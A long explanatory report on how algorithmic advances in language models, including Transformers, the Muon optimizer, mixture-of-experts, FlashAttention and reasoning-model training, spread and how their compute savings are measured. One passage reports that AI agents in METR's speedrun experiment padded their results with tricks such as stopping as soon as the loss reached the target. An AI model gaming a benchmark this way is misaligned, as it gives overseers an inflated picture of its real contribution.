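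Language researchers switched to Transformers within about two years. In early 2018 ELMo, a leading pretrained language model, still used LSTMs. OpenAI published its first GPT, a Transformer, that June, and Google followed with BERT in October. Google released BERT's weights, and the start-up Hugging Face soon offered BERT, GPT and similar models through one free software library. This made it easy to swap one model for another.

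Google began using BERT in its search engine in October 2019, 28 months after the Transformer paper. Adoption was slower where the compute needed to run a model mattered more than the compute needed to train it. An LSTM does the same amount of computation for every token it writes, while a Transformer does more as the text grows. In 2020 Google Translate was using a Transformer to read each sentence and a recurrent network to write the translation, because the recurrent network was faster at that step. LSTMs also remained in use for speech recognition on phones, and the OpenAI system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 used one.

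The Transformer came into use very quickly compared with Gomory's cuts, which took almost 40 years. It already had a large advantage at a scale that many labs could afford, on a translation test for which they had published their own systems' scores. Every later increase in compute widened the gap. Forethought argues that someone would have discovered the design by 2026 anyway, because even a badly built Transformer would by then have clearly beaten an LSTM. An improvement that looked useless below 1e22 FLOP would have been much harder to establish, because only a few companies could have tested it above that scale and they would have had little reason to try.

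## The Muon optimizer: from a public speed contest to large models

Muon is a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Keller Jordan and several collaborators introduced it in October 2024 in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Nine months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon. Researchers still disagree about how much compute Muon saves.

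### How Adam and Muon change the weights

At each training step, the computer processes a batch of text and calculates the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss would rise if each parameter increased. The optimizer turns the gradient into a change in the parameters. Adam does this with two running averages for each parameter: m, of its gradient, and v, of its squared gradient. AdamW, the version that most developers of language models have used, updates a parameter w as follows:

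$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w$$

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term, called weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. If one parameter's gradient stays at 0.001 and another's stays at 10, m/√v is about 1 for both, so both move by about η. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves.

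Adam treats each parameter separately, but most of a network's parameters belong to matrices, by which its layers multiply their inputs. Muon updates each matrix as a whole. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, describe the steps:

1. Add the new gradient G to a fading sum of earlier gradients: M = 0.95M + G.
2. Divide M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and call the result X.
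3. Replace X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, where a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Do this five times.
4. Subtract ηX from the weights.

The third step is a Newton-Schulz iteration. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called its singular values. Each round of the iteration keeps the directions and changes each singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. Over five rounds, a singular value of 0.01 becomes 0.034, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70, while one of 0.5 ends up at 0.77. Values that started 50-fold apart are now within about 10% of each other, so a few strong directions no longer dominate the update.

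Exact orthogonalization would make every singular value 1. Liu and colleagues found that ten rounds came closer to this than five but didn't produce better models. Muon saves some memory because it stores one running quantity per parameter instead of AdamW's two. Developers still use AdamW for the input and output layers and for parameters that don't form matrices.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The contest began in May 2024 with a program that took 45 minutes to train a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2. Under the rules described in METR (2026), entrants have to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, using eight NVIDIA H100 chips. They can change the network, the optimizer, the settings and the low-level code. They publish their programs and have to repeat the training enough times to show that they didn't reach the target by luck.

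| Date | Training time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds |

METR classified the 77 records set by March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Ideas that entrants took directly from papers or software libraries made it 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and new ideas 1.6 times. Early entrants were largely catching up with published research. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists many of the techniques in use by mid-2025, including rotary position encoding and lower-precision arithmetic in the output layer.

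Muon set the third record and made training 1.35 times faster, according to the PyPI page for its software package. Record 12 cut the time by 30%, mostly by adopting FlexAttention, a new PyTorch tool for programming attention efficiently. The contest measures elapsed time rather than FLOP, so such savings count, and so do plain software updates. In 2025 a newer version of PyTorch lowered the record from 178 to 173.8 seconds.

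Most records in 2025 cut the time by less than 3%. Then *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a reduction from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a larger factor than all the other improvements since the start of 2025 combined. Brunborg's program gives the network hints based on n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. This may help a small network in a very short run much more than a large one, which has time to learn common phrases by itself. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method would give a sixfold gain outside the contest.

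The list of records also omits the attempts that failed. In a second analysis, from July, METR (2026) estimated very roughly that people had put about 1,650 hours into the records by April 2026, and that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours. The two prolific contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

One team did publish its failures. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes how three Yale students tried about two dozen changes and got one to work. The existing program trained for 1,440 steps, and stopping at 1,410 gave a loss of 3.283, just above the target. Adding a small correction to the attention layers lowered the loss at 1,410 steps to 3.279, which met the target and saved about 0.6 seconds. Several newer optimizers failed because their running averages needed more than 1,500 steps to become useful. Such a method would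 fail in this contest even if it were excellent for a run of a million steps.

### AI agents in the contest

By March 2026, four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged the ideas behind all four fairly shallow, though those behind recent human records were often similar. One agent, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months. In June, an automated research system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*.

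METR also ran six models, starting from the March record of 85.56 seconds and spending up to $10,000 on each. After METR reran the results to remove lucky ones, Claude Opus 4.8 had improved the program by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions. The apparent gains of two older models disappeared in the reruns. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60% of the improvement from the two best models. Some of the rest came from tricks such as stopping as soon as the loss reached the target.

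Agents have done better in a separate track that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that an agent reached the target in 2,930 steps in May, compared with a human record of 2,990. The agents did about 10,000 training runs and built heavily on methods people had posted. When the company required them to propose original ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline.

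The company later ran 18 models without internet access, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a best result of 2,726 steps, by Claude Fable 5, while the human record had fallen to 2,600. Most of the models found similar ideas, and none of the ideas were fundamentally new. The better models stood out by testing more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed.

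### Moonshot's scaling test and Kimi K2

In February 2025 Liu and colleagues, most of them at Moonshot, reported that Muon's advantage shrank when they trained larger models on more text, so they made two changes to the optimizer.

The first was to add weight decay, which the original version lacked. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. The model learned faster with plain Muon than with AdamW at first, but some weights grew too large. With weight decay, Muon finished ahead of both plain Muon and AdamW.

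The second change corrected the size of the updates. An orthogonalized matrix with A rows and B columns, where B is at least as large as A, has A singular values equal to 1, so the squares of its entries add up to A. Because it has A × B entries, their typical (root-mean-square) size is 1/√B. This is 1/64 for a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix and 1/16 for a 256 by 256 matrix, so the same learning rate changes the entries of the smaller matrix four times as much. Liu and colleagues multiply each update by 0.2√B, which makes the typical size 0.2 for every matrix. AdamW's updates are usually between 0.2 and 0.4, so a developer can switch to Muon and keep the learning rate chosen for AdamW.

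With these changes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training compute to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.9. Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and released the code.

In very large models trained with Muon, the attention scores, which come from multiplying queries by keys, could grow until training became unstable. For Kimi K2, Moonshot also added a rule called QK-Clip to prevent this. When the largest score in part of the network exceeds 100, QK-Clip shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys there. If the largest score is 400, it halves both sets of weights, which brings the score down to 100. Moonshot called the combination of Muon and QK-Clip MuonClip, and reported training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss.

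PyTorch lists other users of Muon, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which used it for GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. Muon is now part of PyTorch, and users can choose between Jordan's way of scaling the updates and Moonshot's. Muon's extra calculations slowed training by about 2% in an NVIDIA test on K2, where each chip did 1,029 trillion operations a second on the model itself with Muon, compared with 1,051 trillion with AdamW.

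K2 shows that Muon can train a very large model, but measuring how much compute Muon saved would require a second trillion-parameter run with a well-tuned AdamW.

### How a poorly tuned reference creates a false gain

Suppose a researcher tests a new optimizer against AdamW at three learning rates. In this invented example, the table gives the billions of training tokens each needs to reach the same loss:

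| Learning rate | AdamW | New optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.002 | 14 | 9 |
| 0.008 | 10 | 15 |

If the researcher takes a learning rate of 0.0006 for AdamW from an old paper but searches for the new optimizer's best rate, the gain is 20/9, or about 2.2. With each optimizer at its own best rate, the gain is 10/9, or about 1.1. Using the same rate for both doesn't solve the problem, because the new optimizer appears twice as efficient at 0.0006 and a third less efficient at 0.008.

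Mistakes this large occur in practice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) started from a GPT-3-based training recipe that several optimizer papers had used as their baseline. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, and many of those papers had claimed a speedup of about two times.

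A comparison can mislead even when the reference optimizer has been tuned. Sophia's developers, who claimed a twofold gain over AdamW, had searched for AdamW's best learning rate. But their program didn't fully shuffle the training text, which limited AdamW to a lower learning rate. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant gain from Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

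The opposite mistake hides real improvements. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, agents sometimes tried a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate, got a bad result, and dropped it.

### Muon against a well-tuned AdamW

AlgoPerf, a competition organized by the industry group MLCommons, was designed to prevent unequal tuning. Entrants in its main track had to submit one set of ranges for their settings for all the tasks, and every entry got the same number of tuning attempts. The organizers timed the entries on identical hardware across several kinds of task. Distributed Shampoo won in the first results, from 2024, training networks about 28% faster than the baseline. Muon came too late to enter, but Shampoo is closely related and also rescales whole matrices, so the result supports the general approach.

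Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, including Muon, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. For models up to about half a billion parameters, they tuned one setting at a time until no change helped, then extrapolated the best settings to the largest model. To calculate each optimizer's gain over AdamW, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match that optimizer.

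The best optimizers all worked on whole matrices, but their advantage shrank as models grew, from a factor of at most 1.4 for the smallest model to about 1.1 for the largest. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon had a slightly lower loss than AdamW but not a higher average benchmark score (67.0 against 67.2). Extending the trend, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter.

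The result for the smallest model is close to the contest's, where Muon's gain was 1.35 at almost the same size. The contest's comparison of Muon with AdamW was probably fair because anyone could compete. If AdamW had only needed a better learning rate, anyone could have found it and claimed a record.

Moonshot's figure of 1.9 is harder to reconcile with these results. Liu and colleagues say they compared Muon with strong AdamW baselines, but Wen and colleagues tried a wider range of settings and found a much smaller gain at around a billion parameters. The estimate from Wen and colleagues seems more reliable for the sizes they tested. The prediction for larger models is much less certain, because they trained nothing above 1.2 billion parameters.

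Later tests count against that prediction. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares optimizers on two mixture-of-experts models. One has 30 billion parameters, uses 3 billion of them per token, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other has 72 billion parameters, uses 8 billion per token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Muon matched or beat AdamW on benchmarks, and its advantage grew with larger batches. These runs used about 5e22 FLOP each, far more than Wen and colleagues' experiments. But they compare scores after equal training, so they don't give a compute-equivalent gain to compare with 1.1 or 1.9.

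Batch size may explain another disagreement. A 2025 benchmark by Andrei Semenov and colleagues ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the benchmark's small batches, which had 100,000 tokens or fewer, compared with at least 400,000 in their own tests. Small batches give noisy gradients, and the two variants are good at averaging out the noise. Large developers use large batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so they may gain more from Muon than a university group would.

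### Other improvements that failed on retest

Wen and colleagues list published gains for five of the optimizers they tested. The claimed gain was twofold for four of them and 1.4-fold for the fifth, SOAP. Only SOAP came close to its published figure, and only for small models. SOAP's developers were also among the few who had tuned AdamW separately. Muon, one of the other four, was a real improvement but a smaller one than claimed.

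Changes to network design have a similar record. In 2021 *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, by Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google, retested dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase. Only a minority meaningfully improved the model, among them SwiGLU and RMSNorm, which are now common in language models. Most of the successful changes were either minor or had been developed in the same codebase the team used for the retest.

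That pattern suggests that many gains depend on details of the original program. The test also put the new designs at a disadvantage, because the team could not retune the settings for each one. Some of the designs that failed could therefore be real improvements that needed a different learning rate. But a change that helps only after careful retuning is less useful to a developer whose training run is too expensive to repeat.

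### Why Muon spread quickly

Muon avoided several of these problems because other people could test it cheaply. The two contributors METR interviewed had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all of theirs. Later entrants started from a program that already contained Muon and could have set a record by replacing it with something better. Muon also had to keep working alongside later changes, as changes to Stockfish do.

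The contest couldn't show whether Muon worked at larger scales. Moonshot had the money to test this, and it found two faults that were easy to miss in a three-minute run. It published the corrections, so Zhipu and others did not have to rediscover them. Moonshot then used Muon in K2, which gave other companies a stronger reason to take it seriously than another small experiment could have.

Few other methods from the contest have spread widely. METR classed a third of the records after January 2025 as new inventions, but Muon is its only example of one that did. Some of the others may also be useful in large models, but testing them there would cost much more than inventing them did.

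## Mixture-of-experts and FlashAttention: ideas that depended on hardware and software

Most large language models now use both mixture-of-experts and FlashAttention. Mixture-of-experts reduces the arithmetic per token but makes it harder to use the chips at full capacity. FlashAttention does slightly more arithmetic than the standard method but runs several times faster. Counting FLOP therefore tends to overstate the benefit of mixture-of-experts and miss the benefit of FlashAttention.

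### How a mixture of experts works

In an ordinary ("dense") Transformer, each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, and every token uses all the parameters of both. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with many such networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) describes how the router scores each expert and turns the scores into weights with the same formula that attention uses.

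The layer runs only the k experts with the largest weights, multiplies each output by its weight, and adds the results. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give weights of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, so with k = 2 the layer skips the last two experts for this token. Training adjusts the router along with the experts.

A model therefore has two sizes, its total parameters and its active parameters, which are the ones used to process a single token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the dimensions of Ling-mini-beta, a pilot for Ant Group's Ling 2.0 models. Each mixture layer has 384 experts and one shared expert that every token uses. The router picks 12 of the 384 for each token, so 13 of the 385 experts run. Each expert has about 2.4 million parameters, and the published totals imply 19 such layers. The experts thus hold about 17.3 billion parameters, of which 0.58 billion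 are active for each token. Attention and the other shared parts bring the model to 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones.

Training compute depends on the number of active parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion per token, so training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3e24 FLOP. A dense model of the same total size would have needed about 30 times as much compute. All trillion parameters still have to fit in the chips' memory.

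### Obstacles and remedies

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) traces the mixture-of-experts idea to papers from 1991 and 1994 by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and others. In those papers the mixture was the whole model, and the gate that Jordan and Jacobs used in 1994 gave every expert some weight, so every expert had to run. Shazeer and colleagues put a mixture between the layers of an LSTM, ran only a few experts per token, and built models with up to 137 billion parameters.

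Shazeer and colleagues blamed the failure of similar attempts partly on hardware. Graphics chips are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, which means choosing between different instructions, so switching whole blocks of a network on and off is more efficient than switching single parameters. Chips also need to process many tokens together to be efficient. If a chip has 1,024 tokens and the router sends each to 4 of 256 experts, each expert gets only 16 tokens on average. Shazeer and colleagues kept one copy of each expert and pooled the tokens from all the chips. With 64 such chips, each expert gets 1,024 tokens on average.

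Pooling means that tokens have to travel between chips, and a cluster can do thousands of times more arithmetic than communication. The remedy was to give each expert a hidden layer with thousands of units, so that it did more work on each token it received. Fedus and colleagues later reduced the traffic by sending each token to a single expert, but that simplification hasn't lasted. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) found in *Slicing and Dicing* that one full-sized expert per token does worse than two half-sized experts that together take the same amount of arithmetic.

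Uneven load was another problem. A router tends to favour a few experts, which then get more training, improve, and attract still more tokens. Fedus and colleagues discouraged this by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{penalty} = 0.01 \times n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

Here n is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens that an expert receives, and P is its average weight. With four experts, the penalty is 0.01 if they are used equally and 0.04 if one expert gets every token with full weight. The researchers also capped the number of tokens each expert accepts, and tokens above the cap skipped the layer. Later software can handle uneven loads without dropping tokens, and Li and colleagues found that keeping those tokens gives a small but consistent improvement.

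Training was also unstable. Training with 16-bit numbers is faster than with 32-bit ones, but a model with 32 experts failed to learn properly when it used 16 bits throughout. Fedus and colleagues used 32 bits only inside the router, which kept training stable at 1,390 examples per second, compared with 1,160 with 32 bits everywhere. Reducing the initial parameters to a tenth of their usual scale also helped stabilize training.

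Small datasets were also an obstacle. Shazeer and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had worked with at most 600,000 images, probably too few to train a model with billions of parameters.

Fedus and colleagues trained models with up to a trillion parameters and released their code, but open developers took a few more years to follow. Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023, and DeepSeek-V2 followed in 2024. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b are also mixtures of experts, and in May 2026 Li and colleagues called the design standard. The adoption lag is about seven years if counted from 2017, but more than 30 if counted from 1991, which is nearly as long as the lag for Gomory's cuts. The shorter figure seems fairer, because the early versions lacked the feature that saves compute.

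### Measured gains and how they change with scale

Shazeer and colleagues tested their mixture-of-experts models on a standard test of predicting news text. After ten passes through the data, the one that used the least computation slightly beat the best published LSTM, with a perplexity of 34.1 against 34.7. It used 6% as many operations per word, a 17-fold reduction. The reduction in chip-hours was smaller, about 8-fold (240 against 1,888 on the same type of chip), partly because the chips performed fewer operations per second on the mixture and partly because the operation count leaves out the final layer.

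The measured speedup also depends on which dense model is used for comparison. A Switch Transformer with 64 experts reached the quality of T5-Base, a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic per token, in a seventh of the time. Compared with T5-Large, a bigger dense model, it was only 2.5 times faster to reach the same quality.

Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models to measure the compute-equivalent gain of mixture-of-experts models over dense models, which they call efficiency leverage. They predicted a gain of more than 7 at 1e22 FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts per token. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model, Ling-mini-beta, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta used about a seventh of the compute. The final losses differed by about 0.01, and Ling-mini-beta had a slightly higher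 average benchmark score, 45.5 against 44.0.

The gain also grew with compute. The fitted formula implies that for this design it rises by roughly 25 to 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. This is much slower than the growth Gundlach and colleagues found in the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, but it conflicts with their assumption that mixture-of-experts models give a constant twofold gain.

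In 2022 Aidan Clark and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that the advantage shrinks as models grow. They trained every model on the same amount of text. Tian and colleagues argue that this put mixtures at a disadvantage, because mixtures do best with fewer active parameters and more text than a dense model with the same compute budget. Li and colleagues' results support this. In more than 2,000 training runs, mixtures consistently failed to beat dense models at 10 and 20 million active parameters but usually beat them at 50 million and above. When the smallest models got 5 to 20 times more text, their results came to resemble those at 50 million, so a researcher who tested the idea only on small models and short runs would have rejected it.

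### The best model per operation and the best per hour

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that counting FLOP leaves out differences in running time. If a mixture-of-experts model cut FLOP by a factor of 7 but took twice as long per operation, it would cut chip time by a factor of only 3.5.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), working at Amazon, found in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* that with a fixed FLOP budget, their fitted scaling law always favoured the sparsest mixture in the range they tested, which uses the smallest share of its parameters for each token. On 512 chips, however, that mixture would take 1.70 times as long per operation as the least sparse one. Splitting the experts into smaller pieces also improved the loss for a given number of operations, but raised the time per operation by a factor of up to 2.66, because small experts give each chip many small calculations and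 a lot of data to exchange.

They then held the hardware and training time constant instead, at 256 chips for 20 days, and searched for the design with the lowest predicted loss. That design was not the sparsest, and it used 1.23e23 FLOP, 36% less than the design that got the most arithmetic out of the same chips.

Real training runs gave some support. At equal FLOP, a model with 5.6 billion active parameters and very small experts led a model with 8.5 billion for much of the run. The larger model took the lead much earlier when the two were compared at equal hardware time, because it got about 1.2 times as much useful arithmetic from each chip. The gap at equal FLOP had almost vanished by the end, so this is weak evidence that the choice of measure lastingly changes which model is ahead.

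### How FlashAttention avoids moving large tables

A graphics chip has a large main memory and a small, much faster memory beside the arithmetic units. In NVIDIA's A100, the main memory holds 40 to 80 GB and delivers up to 2 TB per second. Each of the chip's 108 processors has only 192 KB of on-chip memory, but together these memories deliver about 19 TB per second.

Standard attention compares every token's query with every key and writes the table of scores to main memory. It then reads the scores back to turn them into weights, writes the weights to memory, and reads them again to compute a weighted average of the values. For 1,024 tokens with 64 numbers in each query, the queries contain about 66,000 numbers and the table contains more than a million, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

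Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, get the same result without ever storing the full table:

1. Load a block of keys and values into on-chip memory.
2. Load a block of queries and calculate their scores for those keys.
3. For each query, update the largest score so far, the sum of the weights, and the weighted sum of the values.
4. Repeat for the other blocks of queries, then for the next block of keys and values.

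The difficulty is that each weight depends on all the scores, including those in blocks that the chip hasn't reached. The method therefore keeps provisional sums and corrects them. Suppose a query's scores are 1 and 3 in the first block and 4 and 2 in the second, and the values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. To avoid huge numbers, the program subtracts the largest score so far before taking exponentials:

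| Step | Largest score | Sum of weights | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first block | 3 | 1.135 | 21.35 |
| Old sums multiplied by e^(3−4) | 4 | 0.418 | 7.86 |
| After adding the second block | 4 | 1.553 | 43.27 |

The output is 43.27/1.553, or 27.9, exactly what standard attention would give apart from rounding.

Training needs the weights again later to calculate gradients. Standard attention keeps them in main memory, while FlashAttention recalculates them block by block. This adds arithmetic but still saves time. Dao and colleagues measured both methods on the attention step of a medium-sized GPT-2:

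| | Standard | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

Measured in FLOP, the gain for this step is 0.89, a loss of efficiency. Measured in time, it is 5.7.

### Training times and longer contexts

Attention is only part of a model, so whole training runs speed up by less. These runs each used eight A100 chips:

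| Model and older program | Older program | FlashAttention | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, Hugging Face | 21.0 days | 6.9 days | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 medium, Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days | 1.7 |
| BERT-large, NVIDIA's record-setting program | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 1.15 |

The gain is smaller when the older program is better. BERT also processed passages of only 512 tokens, and attention takes a smaller share of the time for passages of that length than it does for longer ones.

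Researchers had already proposed many approximate forms of attention that need far less arithmetic, but many of them were no faster in practice and few people adopted them. On a set of tasks with 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, an approximate method called Reformer was 1.3 times as fast as standard attention, while FlashAttention, which computes attention exactly, was 2.4 times as fast.

FlashAttention's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square, so longer texts fit on a chip. A small GPT-2 trained with FlashAttention on 4,096 tokens at a time took 3.6 days to train and reached a perplexity of 17.5. With Megatron-LM and 1,024 tokens at a time, training took 4.7 days and the model reached a perplexity of 18.2. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that the amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the length.

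Two later versions of FlashAttention made better use of newer chips without changing what attention calculates. Tri Dao reported in 2023 that FlashAttention-2 was about twice as fast as the original, mainly because it divided the work better among a chip's processors. FlashAttention-3, from 2024, was 1.5 to 2 times faster than FlashAttention-2 on NVIDIA's H100.

### How FlashAttention became a default

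Dao and colleagues had to write FlashAttention in low-level code for NVIDIA chips, and warned that such code might not carry over to other chip designs. Few model developers could have written it themselves, but they didn't need to after March 2023, ten months after the paper, when PyTorch 2.0 added a standard attention function that uses FlashAttention automatically if the chip and the inputs allow it. Hugging Face later made that function the default for many of its models, so developers who updated these libraries could get the faster method without having heard of it.

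This was possible because the output is the same. Users didn't have to retrain a model, retune its settings or check its quality, just as the fusion researchers could replace a linear solver without rewriting their physics code. A mixture of experts is a different model, so each developer has to decide to train one and then solve the load and communication problems on its own cluster.

### Saving compute or making more of it usable

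Beren Millidge argues in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) that work on model design is mainly meant to remove bottlenecks that keep larger training runs from working, rather than to lower the loss at a fixed amount of compute. Millidge gives mixture-of-experts as an example, saying that the largest dense models have hundreds of billions of parameters and the largest sparse ones about 10 trillion. Patel and Han make the same argument about FlashAttention.

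Mixture-of-experts only partly fits this description. It removes a limit on the number of parameters, but a sparse model with 10 trillion parameters need not use more compute than a much smaller dense one. It also saves compute in the ordinary way, by lowering the loss at a fixed amount of compute, and this gave a sevenfold gain in Tian and colleagues' test.

FlashAttention saves no FLOP but lets a cluster do more useful arithmetic per day. It cut the training time of a small GPT-2 from 4.7 days to 2.7, so whether it counts as a saving depends on whether we measure FLOP or chip time. A lab that rents a cluster for a month and trains 1.7 times faster can use 1.7 times as many FLOP. Estimates from published models would then attribute FlashAttention's contribution to compute rather than to better algorithms.

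Millidge's argument is strongest for changes that prevent failures. Normalizing queries and keys, for example, hardly affects the loss of a small model but can keep a large run stable. Its compute-equivalent gain in a small experiment would be close to 1. If the large run would break down without it, no amount of extra compute would let the old method match the new one, so the gain has no finite value.

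### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Most of the methods behind them existed by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications these methods need. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips, a type of chip originally developed for video games.

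The history of mixture-of-experts partly supports Hooker's argument. Slow branching and slow communication held the idea back, but so did small datasets and routers that overused a few experts. Its supporters also adapted the idea to existing chips, rather than waiting for a new kind, by making each expert an ordinary dense network. Switching off individual parameters, a more flexible form of sparsity, had no such workaround in 2020, and Hooker lists it among the techniques that hardware did not then support.

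FlashAttention depends more clearly on hardware, because its advantage comes from the gap between fast arithmetic and slow main memory. Millidge notes that chips from Groq and Cerebras, which rely on on-chip memory, reverse the usual constraints, so that memory capacity is the scarcest resource and moving data is fast. FlashAttention would presumably help much less on such chips, and mixtures of experts, which use a lot of memory to save arithmetic, would be less attractive.

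By making exact attention fast, FlashAttention also removed much of the reason to use approximations, at least for texts of moderate length. A rival design might have looked better too if someone had put as much work into its low-level code. Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to test. Designing a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so researchers can rarely find out how a rejected idea would have done on hardware made for it.

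## Reasoning models: gains that training compute does not show

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and published its training method. These models became much better at mathematics and programming with little extra training compute, partly because they use far more compute on each answer.

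### How DeepSeek trained R1

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Scoring is easiest when a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, directly from its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes its two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between a pair of markers. The training procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

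1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program gives each answer i a reward r.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group to get the answer's advantage:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.

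If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so training needs problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

R1-Zero learns to reason without being shown how. If longer reasoning leads to correct answers more often, training makes longer reasoning more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model's answers grew longer and more accurate during training, and that it began to reconsider earlier steps, often after writing a word like "wait".

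R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds several training stages. DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, it trained the model on selected good answers and other material, such as writing tasks. It then used a second round of reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

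*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. That share has probably risen at other companies. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1.

### Three kinds of compute

The compute-equivalent gain compares two methods by training compute alone. A reasoning model's capability depends on the compute used for pretraining, post-training, and generating each answer.

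Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N active parameters, a third of what training on a token takes. With 30 billion active parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 3e13 FLOP and a 10,000-token answer takes 6e14. If training took 3e24 FLOP, generating 5 billion of the longer answers would use as much compute as training. A method that halves training compute but makes answers 20 times longer could therefore increase a developer's total compute.

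Pretraining loss shows none of the gain from reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' losses in late 2026, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports these figures for OpenAI's models. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
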